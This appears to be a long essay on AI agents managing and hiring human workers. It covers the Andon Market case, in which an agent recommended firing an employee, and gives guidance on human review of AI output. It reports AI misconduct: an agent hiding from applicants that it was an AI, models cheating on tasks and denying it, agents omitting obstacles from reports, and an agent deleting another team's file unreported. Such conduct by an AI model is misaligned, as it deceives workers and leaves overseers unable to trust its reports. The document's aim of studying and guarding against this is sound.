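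Suppose an agent pays one person to photograph the back door of an office, another to note when the cleaners arrive and a third to collect a parcel of overalls. Each task looks harmless. Human criminals also split up work this way, but they have to find and manage their helpers, whereas an agent can handle conversations with hundreds of helpers at once. The right to refuse doesn't help much, because none of the three people sees any reason to refuse.

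This makes safety the one argument that applies fully at step one. An agent that can make an attractive offer does not need the power to punish. The safety argument hardly applies to the canteen program, which can only allocate three known tasks, but it does apply to agents with open-ended goals, money to spend and access to strangers. For those agents, an employer or marketplace can check who is behind each task, tell workers what the task is for, cap the agent's spending and have a person approve any new kind of task.

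### Losing influence little by little

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most far-reaching argument. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. In the United States, for instance, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, which gives workers money to spend and firms a reason to make what workers want.

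If AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions no longer depend on people. People then have less money and leverage, so they are less able to steer those institutions deliberately. This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Firms that keep strict human oversight would lose business to firms that hand decisions to faster systems, so even managers who see the danger would have reason to hand over decisions too. The richest firms could then use their money to influence the laws that might have stopped them. In the worst case, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens to them.

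A firm whose AI directs human staff still needs those staff, who can strike or resign, but it no longer needs a human supervisor's judgement. A supervisor can refuse to pass on an illegal order or warn the people who would have to carry it out. As a company automates more layers of management, it has fewer people who might do that.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to the assumption, common to gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. People who are losing their income might well vote for limits on AI, or unrest might disrupt the industry first. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that AI would also affect politics and culture, which could make such resistance harder to organise. Nobody has data that could settle this, since such a gradual loss of influence would be unprecedented.

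Lazar makes a related argument on a smaller scale. Work is a kind of informal education, and people who spend their days carrying out unexplained instructions may get worse at questioning decisions and making them together. A worker at a British supermarket warehouse said people there kept repeating the phrase "just trust the system". Adam Smith had the same worry about repetitive factory work. The evidence is thin, however. Researchers who studied whether democratic workplaces make people better at democracy got inconclusive results, partly because there are so few such workplaces.

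Disempowerment depends on how many firms hand over authority and how important the decisions are, so it can't be tied to any one step of the scale, and a single canteen adds almost nothing to it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, an employer that abstains alone also does little good, because rivals will take its customers. Their argument therefore mainly supports laws or agreements that bind a whole industry.

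### What an AI boss could do better

The case for letting machines give orders rests mostly on how badly some people manage. Some supervisors give their friends better work or demand sexual favours in return for good hours, and a program does neither. The lack of favouritism may be why the Alibaba warehouse workers found machine assignment fairer. An app that sets the rota could be an improvement for someone whose supervisor harasses her.

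Prejudice can still affect who gets work when software assigns it. If an app relies on customers' ratings, it passes on whatever the customers feel. One driver in research cited by Muldoon and Raekstad complained of being "at the mercy of random people". Software can also learn favouritism from the past decisions an employer trains it on.

Applying one rule to everyone can also protect workers from domination. If the employer publishes the rule and can't change it without notice, workers are less exposed to anyone's whims than they are under most human managers. Few systems seem to offer this protection yet. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) reports that some workers value the apparent objectivity of these systems, while many feel less in control and less certain what performance the employer expects. A consistent rule doesn't reduce that uncertainty if workers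 can't read it.

Software is also available at any hour and does not get impatient with silly questions. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which workers were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent an obvious question than to ask their manager. But asking for information is different from taking orders, so an employer can get this benefit at step one and leave the assignments to a person.

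Some people would rather have an AI boss, and a ban would overrule them for their own good. Without a ban, people who dislike the idea could still turn down such a job, provided they had others to choose from. This is a good argument for allowing AI bosses where jobs are plentiful. Where one employer dominates a town, allowing them may leave every worker there with an AI boss.

### What people say they want

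Most Americans say they don't want an AI boss. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults in March whether they would work under an AI program that assigned their tasks and set their hours. Eighty percent were unwilling and 15% were willing. At least three-quarters were unwilling at every income level.

| Group | Willing to have an AI supervisor |
|---|---|
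| Household income under $50,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 11% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 12% |
| Over $200,000 | 13% |
| White-collar workers | 11% |
| Blue-collar workers | 16% |

Poorer people were somewhat more willing. They may have worse human bosses, or they may be less able to turn down any job, and the poll doesn't show which. Someone who favours free choice would cite the 20% as a real preference, while someone who doubts that workers freely consent would attribute it to need. The gap between white-collar and blue-collar workers is small and could be due to chance.

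Other surveys suggest that people object more to AI deciding than to AI helping. Rutgers University's survey report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, found people more open to AI assisting with some high-stakes decisions than making them alone. It also found that 31% of employed adults say their job requires them to use AI. Gallup (2026), reporting on the polling company's survey with Bentley University, found that the share of people who think AI is worse than humans at recommending whom to hire had hardly changed, although opinions had shifted on other tasks.

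Two trade publications offer more striking figures but weaker evidence. Meyers (2026), in *85% Reject an AI Boss*, reports a poll that the publisher ran among readers of its own technology newsletter, who do not represent workers in general. Cawley (2026) reports a more favorable figure in *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them more productive*. Even if accurate, that figure is compatible with the Quinnipiac result, since people can expect to be more productive under a boss they would rather not have.

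These polls ask about something most respondents have never tried. Participants in experiments, such as the Lego builders with their robot, were often less hostile, but nobody in the Lego experiment could lose their income. Quinnipiac also didn't tell respondents whether workers could refuse a task or appeal to a person, so its poll doesn't show how many of the 80% would accept an AI boss under those conditions.

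### Three positions

A *prohibition* would keep AI at step one, where it may suggest tasks but only a person may assign them. The philosophers Wesche described come closest to this view. A prohibition would prevent the domination and indignity that come specifically from software, but it would also forbid harmless systems, such as a canteen rota that everyone likes, and leave workers with human managers who may be worse. It would still let an agent on a marketplace make offers, and the safety argument depends only on such offers.

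Under *permission with a right to refuse and appeal*, AI may assign work if workers can refuse it and can appeal to a person with the power to change the decision. A right to refuse any task without penalty would keep every system at step two, which wouldn't work for many jobs because some unpleasant tasks, such as cleaning the bins, have to be done. In a workable version, the employer could penalise refusal at step three only after a person had heard the worker's reason. At step four, a person would have to decide whether to penalise it. A paper for workers and unions from Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, similarly warns that without attention to context, consent and accountability, these systems may deepen inequality and erode trust. The rights to refuse and appeal work only if people dare to use them, and Buchanan and Macaulay (2026), in *When your boss is an AI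 bot*, say employers must prepare staff to challenge AI bosses and override them when necessary.

The third position treats an AI manager *like any other management tool*. Employers have long directed people with clocks, spreadsheets and targets, and general rules on pay, safety and discrimination already apply to whatever they use. Econlib's *Algorithmic Management, Monitoring, and Control*, a free-market commentary, shares the impatience behind this view, remarking that it has become hard to read about workplace policy without meeting the term "algorithmic management". This position avoids banning useful software, but rules written for older tools may miss what is new about agents, which can answer messages, change their plans and hire strangers.

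People who disagree about these positions often disagree about facts.

| Factual question | Supporters of prohibition tend to expect | Supporters of refusal and appeal tend to expect | Supporters of the "any other tool" view tend to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can workers refuse or leave? | Rarely, whatever the rules | Yes, if rules protect them | Usually, because employers compete for staff |
| Do appeals change decisions? | No, people approve what the AI recommends | Yes, if the person has time and authority | Ordinary complaints procedures are enough |
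| Is AI fairer than human managers? | No | It depends on the system and the manager | Usually |
| Do small handovers of authority add up across firms? | Yes, and they are hard to reverse | Yes, but law can limit them | No |

The evidence so far favours the middle column on fairness, since the gains seem to depend on whom the software replaces. No single answer about workers' ability to refuse will fit both the nurse and the courier, which is a reason to write protections for workers who can't leave. The arguments about domination and dignity support letting workers refuse and appeal at step three and, at step four, banning dismissal without a real human decision. Agents that hire strangers need separate limits, because refusal and appeal don't protect workers from dangers they can't see.

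Someone may think it degrading to take orders from a machine even when the orders are fair and the worker is content, and no survey can refute that. But an employer can learn a good deal about its own system by recording how often workers refuse tasks, what work they are offered afterwards and how many appeals succeed. If nobody has refused a task in six months, the employer should ask the workers why, preferably through someone who has no say over their shifts.

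## What happened when a language model managed shop staff

In August 2026, an AI agent called Luna recommended dismissing a worker at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and the worker lost the job. Luna, built on Anthropic's language model Claude, had run the shop since April. Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human employee. The case is small, but the published accounts are detailed enough to distinguish Luna's decisions from those people made.

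### Opening the shop

Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to find out where they fail. It signed a three-year lease and let its agent Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", according to the lab's launch post as quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna got $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It keeps in touch with the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

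Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some got an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that mentioning this in the job listing would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That is probably true, since most Americans say they don't want an AI boss, and it is also why applicants need to know. People can't agree to work for an AI if they think they are talking to a human manager. An employer can easily prevent this by writing the disclosure into the advert instead of leaving it to the agent.

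The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on sale. In April, Good Morning America reported that the shop had taken in $2,000, against rent of about $7,500 a month and $15,000 spent on stock. By August the shop had still not made a profit, although Andon Labs said it had never expected one.

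In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't take payment because nobody had authorised the staff to do so. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, and the mugs arrived broken. Most shops let staff take payment when a human manager is away.

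### How much authority Luna had

Thirteen days after the opening, Luna published Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post about what it controlled. It had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' schedules without prior approval. It referred broken tools and uncertain strategy questions to what it called "the Board". When asked whether it could fire people, it answered, "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly".

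A language model's description of its own powers is poor evidence of what they are, and Luna's left out the important fact that Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the lab as saying "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." Luna needed the lab to end someone's employment, although it could order stock such as seafood by itself.

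The reports disagree about which Claude model Luna was using by August. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which quotes the lab's post of 14 August, names Opus 4.8. So does TechFeed, in a Japanese summary of an article from the technology site The Decoder. Il Sole 24 Ore's *andon market opens in san francisco* had named Sonnet 4.6 in April. Most likely, the lab switched to Opus 4.8 after the opening and The Next Web gave the earlier model.

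### The dismissal, step by step

The record of the firing is more complicated than the title of Perrigo's TIME article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), suggests.

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired the worker. The handbook included a fairly ordinary lateness rule that Luna had decided on itself. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal.

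Luna then stopped using the handbook, although nobody had decided to suspend the rule. The lab said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model can work only with the text in front of it, so an agent that runs for months has to store notes and look them up again. The handbook must still have been stored somewhere, because Luna found it when told to search.

The worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. If the lateness was spread evenly, the third late arrival came at about the fourth shift. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

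Barmann (2026) describes other problems in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. The worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then reversed its decision, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

It is unclear how firmly Luna dealt with the lateness. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes months of escalating warnings and extra training. But TechFeed cites an earlier Andon Labs post, which said that Luna and the agent at the lab's Stockholm café had given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The earlier post may cover a different period. The answer affects whether the dismissal was fair, because a worker whose manager keeps overlooking lateness can reasonably conclude that it is allowed.

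People at Andon Labs stepped in with a first prompt, which told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". They therefore decided that the matter needed action, when to raise it and which employee it concerned. The second instruction was also leading. A neutral one would have asked Luna to check everyone's attendance against the handbook.

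After finding and reading its own rule, Luna first recommended keeping the worker and giving them a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and Ynet describe it as a formal warning, while TechFeed describes it as only a verbal one.

In a second prompt, a researcher told Luna that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the breach of the spending rules, the ignored instructions and the general unreliability. It offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

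This prompt may have influenced Luna in two ways. The researcher corrected a factual mistake, and a manager who thinks a worker has had no warnings will naturally propose one. But Luna's employer had also just objected to a mild answer, and language models tend to go along with the people who instruct them. The lab could test which mattered more by giving the same agent the complete record from the start and asking an open question.

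People at the lab reviewed the recommendation, chose dismissal over the improvement plan, and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna favored breaking the news in a conversation, so a human had to do it.

People started the process, supplied the fact that changed the recommendation, and made the final choice. Luna wrote the rule, weighed the evidence and argued for dismissal. The lab wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us". This falls short of step four on the scale of authority, where an AI disciplines or dismisses staff, because the people involved knew the case and had a real alternative.

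It came closer than that suggests, though. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said the lab would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical, and that this one was neither. If those are the only grounds for stepping in, a dismissal that is legal but unwise will go through. An employer that reviews an AI's recommendations should decide beforehand whether its reviewers are judging if a recommendation is allowed or if it is right. Under the law on automated decisions, it also matters how real the human involvement was.

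### What the case suggests about consistency

Luna wrote an exact rule but did not apply it for most of the worker's time at the shop, so it did not show the consistency that advocates expect of software. Ordinary attendance software would have reliably counted to three. An employer who wants consistent discipline should therefore use a conventional program to count and a language model, if at all, only to draft the letter.

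Most of the evidence from the shop suggests that Luna was too lenient as a manager. The earlier post also reported that Luna and the café's agent had approved all 26 time-off requests they received. A manager that agrees to everything can be pleasant to work for, but it can also approve things it shouldn't. Luna once approved a schedule with work on seven days a week, which may have broken California's labour rules.

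One of Luna's other employees told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, and he thought his former colleague had been unreliable. He was more concerned that Luna ran the shop unprofitably. His account doesn't support the fear that an AI manager would be overbearing, but Luna hardly supervised him and Andon Labs guaranteed his pay, advantages that a courier whose app penalises every refusal doesn't have.

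### Other models, and a replacement

Andon Labs then gave the dismissal case to seven AI models, three times each. It ran a similar test on hiring a replacement. Luna had quickly proposed a candidate, who Barmann reports had missed the first interview and may have lacked the right qualifications. TechFeed reports the results.

| Question in the replay | Result |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the worker? | Four of the seven models recommended it in all three runs; GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
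| Hire the candidate? | Yes in 21 of 21 runs |
| After a reminder of the dismissed worker's problems, check references before hiring? | Yes in 18 of 21 runs |
| Hire after a paid trial shift, although no referee could be reached? | Yes in 17 of 21 runs |

The lab concluded that more capable models recommend dismissal more consistently. The trend is plausible, but three runs per model are very few. A model that recommends dismissal half the time would do so in all three runs one time in eight. GPT-5.6 Terra doesn't fit the trend neatly, and the lab did not explain its result. Someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model known for agreeing with its users too readily, would not fire the worker. The lab then tested GPT-4o, which chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

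Petersson warned Inc., whose report The Star carried, that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. But he also said that a human boss would have fired this worker much sooner, and that the experiment did not show that an AI is more ruthless.

The replay can't show whether newer models are harsher. The handbook allowed dismissal for repeated lateness and the worker was late for about three-quarters of the shifts, so a model that recommends dismissal may just be following the policy more reliably. A better test would include workers who should keep their jobs, such as one who was late five times because of a sick child and told the manager each time. Recommending that worker's dismissal would indicate harshness, because a model that was only more consistent would recognize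 that the lateness was excused.

The hiring results are more worrying for an employer because the models were so uniform. They treated the candidate's many job changes as broad experience. After the reminder, most of them wanted references, but when Luna couldn't reach any of the people the candidate had listed, it went ahead with a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the candidate. Andon Labs finally required at least one confirmed reference. Luna couldn't get one, so the candidate did not get the job.

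A second model's opinion would not have helped, because every model gave the same first answer. A fixed condition that a person had set stopped the hire. Employers can set such conditions for any decision that is hard to undo.

### The vending machine and the café

Andon Labs had already worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money in the first phase. It claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase it had a better model, a customer database, inventory tools and payment links, and the project expanded to San Francisco, New York and London. Revenue improved and far fewer weeks made a loss, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

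The lab also put a Claude vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the journalists persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5. The journalists were mostly playing, but an AI manager's employees have stronger reasons to try the same thing, such as to get an afternoon off or a warning cancelled. An agent that gives in to persuasion will favour whoever argues best, even though software is supposed to prevent favouritism.

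In Stockholm the lab opened a café with an agent called Mona in charge. According to Fortune, when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the advert, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made job offers by itself. Its purchasing was less successful. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too quickly. The staff put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

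The baristas took direction from an AI and also checked its work. Like the optimiser at Peru's environmental agency, Mona lacked knowledge that the people on site had, and a barista who followed its suggestion about the oven could have been hurt. This informal checking worked because the staff felt free to tell the manager it was wrong, and even to make fun of it in front of customers. People who fear a penalty for refusing an instruction are less likely to speak up.

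### Agents that book people by the job

Luna and Mona manage staff who have an employer, whereas RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents hire people for single tasks. A worker there may never learn whether a person or a program hired them. The site also provides much weaker evidence of how AI manages people, because the available figures measure different things.

A registered worker has offered to do tasks but may never get one, and an advertised task may find no taker. Only a completed and paid task that an agent posted shows that somebody worked for an agent. The job ads that Semafor counted therefore don't show how many workers registered or how many jobs were finished, and the tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar examined are not a count of completed work either. Even a real purchase by an agent, such as the convention's beer delivery, involves little management, because the agent doesn't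 have to keep a rota or an attendance record.

The marketplace could show how much work agents buy by publishing the number of paid tasks completed each month and counting separately the tasks that people posted. Until it does, a large number of registrations mostly shows that many people are looking for work.

### How far the Andon Market case can be trusted

Andon Market is a single shop with a handful of employees, and it has had one dismissal. Most of the details come from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention and could choose which episodes to publish. Its accounts include many embarrassing failures, but these are also good publicity for a company that studies how agents fail. Barmann calls the shop a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup, but concedes that it could be an early sign of what ordinary businesses will do.

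The lab's position on human oversight fits somewhat awkwardly with its own experience. *Andon Labs*, its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, says that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage" and advertises organisations that run without them. In San Francisco, however, people at the lab noticed the problem Luna had missed, corrected Luna's view of the facts and blocked a doubtful hire. The profile's claim may be about larger organisations, where people can't check so much. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the lab's network of vending machines was small enough for its staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. A chain with 500 shops could not watch each AI manager that closely, so it would probably discover a lost handbook much later, or when a dismissed worker complained.

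The case is also unusual because the lab guaranteed the workers' pay, and its reviewers had no need to cut wages or meet a sales target. An ordinary employer under pressure might more readily accept a recommendation to dismiss a worker, especially if doing so saved money. The employer might also find it convenient to blame the software, which raises the separate problem of who should be held responsible for the decision.

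Finally, developers have released stronger models since August. Better memory could keep the AI manager from losing the handbook but might not improve its hiring decisions, and a model that acts without reminders would also start dismissals without them. In this case, the reminder brought people into the decision early. An employer using a newer agent would have to arrange early human review deliberately, for instance by having the software alert a person at the first formal warning, while the worker can still do something about it.

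## Setting up human review of AI-generated work

Andon Labs had one shop to watch, so its staff could step in whenever something looked wrong. An employer whose AI drafts hundreds of letters or code changes a day has to decide beforehand which ones a person will check, when, with what information, and with what power to stop them. It also has to record what the checks find so it can later decide whether to check more or less.

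### Sorting outputs by the harm an error would do

The first step is to ask what would happen if an output were wrong and nobody noticed. The housing association whose clerk checks replies to tenants might sort the replies like this:

| Reply | What an error could do | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms receipt of a repair request | The tenant writes again | A random sample |
| Gives a date for a visit | The tenant waits at home for nobody | Every reply, on the day it goes out |
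| Concerns gas, heating in winter or eviction | Injury, or the loss of a home | Every reply, before it goes out |

The amount of checking needed also depends on whether the association can undo the harm and whether it would hear about it. A second letter can correct a wrong date. But a tenant who is wrongly told that she must pay for a repair may pay without complaining. Errors of this kind need more checking than the number of complaints suggests.

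A person should write the rule that decides which AI outputs need human review, and an ordinary program should apply it, for example by holding back every reply to a message that mentions gas. If the AI decides which of its own outputs need review, nobody catches the ones it wrongly lets through.

Figures from Utah give an idea of how many cases this could affect. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of clinicians' prescriptions there, and in the first phase physicians reviewed every case. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information first, such as lab results. Those were about 6.5% of all cases, and no physician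 would have seen them if physicians had reviewed only the cases the AI referred.

The physicians also thought that 31% of the referrals, or nearly 9% of all cases, were overly cautious. Too much caution wastes their time but is safer than too little. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

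### When a check pays for itself

A check costs about the same whether or not the item is wrong, but it saves money only if the item contains an error and the reviewer catches it. The average saving per check is therefore the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers catch, times the cost of an error. Review pays when

error rate × share caught × cost of an error > cost of a check.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 items, of which 5% are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, each missed error costs $200 and each check costs $4. The first row of the table shows that checking everything leaves the employer $2,000 better off. The other rows show what happens if the employer switches to a better model that gets only 2% wrong.

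| Items checked | Errors | Caught | Saved | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, with 5% wrong | 50 | 30 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| All 1,000, with 2% wrong | 20 | 12 | $2,400 | $4,000 |
| Only the 200 riskiest, with 2% wrong overall | 15 | 9 | $1,800 | $800 |
| Only the other 800 | 5 | 3 | $600 | $3,200 |

The break-even error rate is the cost of a check divided by the product of the share of errors caught and the cost of an error, which is $4 ÷ (0.6 × $200), or 3.3%. If the error rate falls to 2%, checking everything costs more than it saves. Checking the riskiest fifth is still worthwhile if the employer can identify a fifth that contains 15 of every 20 errors. Sorting items well by risk therefore becomes more important as the model improves.

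The share of errors that reviewers catch matters as much as the error rate. When 5% of items are wrong, review is worthwhile only if reviewers catch at least 40% of the errors. They often catch a small share because people come to trust output that is usually right.

The rule leaves out some costs. If correcting each error that reviewers catch costs $20, and they also wrongly reject 2% of the correct items at $20 each, the gain in the first row falls from $2,000 to $1,020. An average error cost of $200 can also mislead, because it could mean that nearly every error costs $50 and one in a thousand costs $150,000. The employer should then put the kind of item that could lead to such a costly error in a separate group.

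The calculation should not be the only basis for the decision when someone could be injured or lose a job. An employer would naturally count the firm's loss from a wrongful dismissal, which may be much smaller than the worker's. The law also requires a person to decide in some of these cases, whatever the result of the calculation.

### Before release, after release or by sample

Review before release can prevent all of the harm but delays delivery, while review after release prevents only the harm that has not happened yet. If catching a wrong letter the next day prevents half of its cost, each error caught saves $100 instead of $200, and the break-even error rate doubles to 6.7%. Later review therefore suits work that is urgent and easy to correct.

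Checking a sample prevents very little harm. If reviewers check one item in ten and catch 60% of the errors there, they catch 6% of all errors. A sample is for estimating how often the AI is wrong, and for this the number of items checked matters more than the percentage checked. When 5% of items are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a one-in-five chance of containing no errors. If 2% are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of errors, they have to check about 250 items to be 95% sure of finding at least one error.

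The sample has to be random. A reviewer who looks only at letters that tenants complained about can't estimate the error rate of the rest.

### What the reviewer has to see

A well-written letter can still be wrong. Suppose the language model could not open the repairs calendar and took the date of the plumber's visit from the tenant's message, in which she had asked for Tuesday. The clerk can catch this error only if her screen shows the calendar entry, or the lack of one, next to the draft. She also needs the tenant's original message and any rule the reply relies on, such as who pays for a repair. If she has to search for these herself, each check takes longer and she will probably skip some of the searches.

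An agent that acts through tools may also leave problems out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, found that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than an earlier model, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. An employer can likewise require every report to list what the agent could not open, find or finish.

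That list is useful but not enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

The safety company Gray Swan has measured how often agents cheat in more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The following rates come from the tracker and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

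| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, which matters to employers who choose such models for their low price.

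In one of the test cases, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A reviewer who saw only the amount of free space would have approved the work. A list of the deleted files, with the team that used each one, would have revealed the problem.

Reviewers of an agent's work need a log of its actions that the agent did not write. The log should include the files the agent changed or deleted, the messages it sent and the money it spent. Few reviewers will read all of a 3,000-step log, so a program should pick out the few actions that are hard to undo or outside the task. The program can also check the agent's report against the log and flag, for example, a citation of a file the agent never opened.

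The rates also affect how much review is worth paying for. If cheating were the only kind of error, a $4 check that catches 60% of it would be worth the price with Gemini 4 Neon if each instance of cheating cost the employer more than about $83, and with GPT-6.2 Astra if each cost more than about $833. Gray Swan's scenarios are not an employer's own tasks, so the ranking is more useful than the exact percentages. An employer should test a model on its own work before relying on either.

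### The power to reject

A reviewer who can only comment has no control over what is released. A clerk reviewing AI-written letters, for example, should be able to approve a letter, correct it, reject it or pass it to someone who knows more, without first asking her manager. If she does nothing because she is ill or busy, the letter should wait. Some systems release items automatically after a set time, so when there is a backlog, items go out unreviewed.

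Rejecting should also take no more effort than approving. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer will approve doubtful cases. The employer can ask reviewers to choose a short reason from a menu for either decision. It should leave rejections out of any measure of the reviewer's speed, or count them as finished work.

AI errors often come in batches, because the same model with the same instructions makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the clerk finds three letters that promise compensation the association does not pay, there are probably more. She should be able to stop all letters of that kind at once, and someone needs the authority to withdraw any already sent.

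### Why a busy reviewer causes long delays

A reviewer who can check ten items a day can't comfortably receive nine and a half, because several items may arrive at once and some take far longer to check than others. The reviewer also can't use a quiet morning to get ahead, since the later items haven't arrived yet.

The standard model of a queue assumes random arrivals and random checking times. Call the average number of arrivals a day *a* and the reviewer's capacity *c*. Over a long period, the queue must grow from *n* items to *n* + 1 as often as it shrinks from *n* + 1 to *n*. Each additional item in the queue is therefore *a/c* times as likely as the one before. Adding up the possibilities gives an average of *a*/(*c* − *a*) items waiting or under review. Dividing by the arrivals per day gives the average time that an item spends in the queue and in review:

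time = 1/(*c* − *a*).

| Arrivals a day (capacity 10) | Items waiting or under review | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | half a day |
| 9 | 9 | one day |
| 9.5 | 19 | two days |
| 9.9 | 99 | ten days |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals adds less than a fifth more work but makes everyone wait four times as long. At ten or more, the queue grows without limit. An AI can easily cause this, because it can produce more drafts at almost no cost while the reviewer's capacity stays the same.

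Reviewers under pressure can shorten the queue by reading faster. Suppose they halve the time per item, which reduces the cost of a check to $2, but then catch only 20% of the errors instead of 60%. If 5% of items are wrong and each error costs $200, a check saves $2 on average, so the review clears the queue but has no net benefit.

There are better ways to shorten it. Adding a second reviewer who takes items from the same queue cuts the average time at 9.5 arrivals from two days to about an eighth of a day. Sending only the riskiest fifth of the items to the original reviewer works about as well, if those items take no longer to check than the others. The employer can also limit how many unreviewed items the AI has at once, so that it stops producing until the reviewer catches up.

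### Recording the results

For each check, the employer should record the kind of item, the version of the AI, the reviewer's decision, the time the check took and the type of any error. The employer should add errors found after approval to the same record, because otherwise it would show no mistakes for a reviewer who approves everything.

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the hardest number to find, because nobody knows how many they missed. A second reviewer can help estimate it by checking the same items without seeing the first one's decisions. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in 1,000 items, the second finds 10, and six of these are the same. The first reviewer caught six of the second's ten, which suggests a share of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 20, so both reviewers missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because two people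 tend to miss the same difficult errors. But an employer that does this for a few hundred items can use the break-even rule with a measured share instead of a guess.

### Loosening review in stages

Utah's acne pilot is a useful model for reducing review step by step. In October 2026 the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments. It treats adults without severe acne and offers only topical treatments, not oral medicines. These limits keep the likely harm of an error low before any physician looks at a case.

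| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
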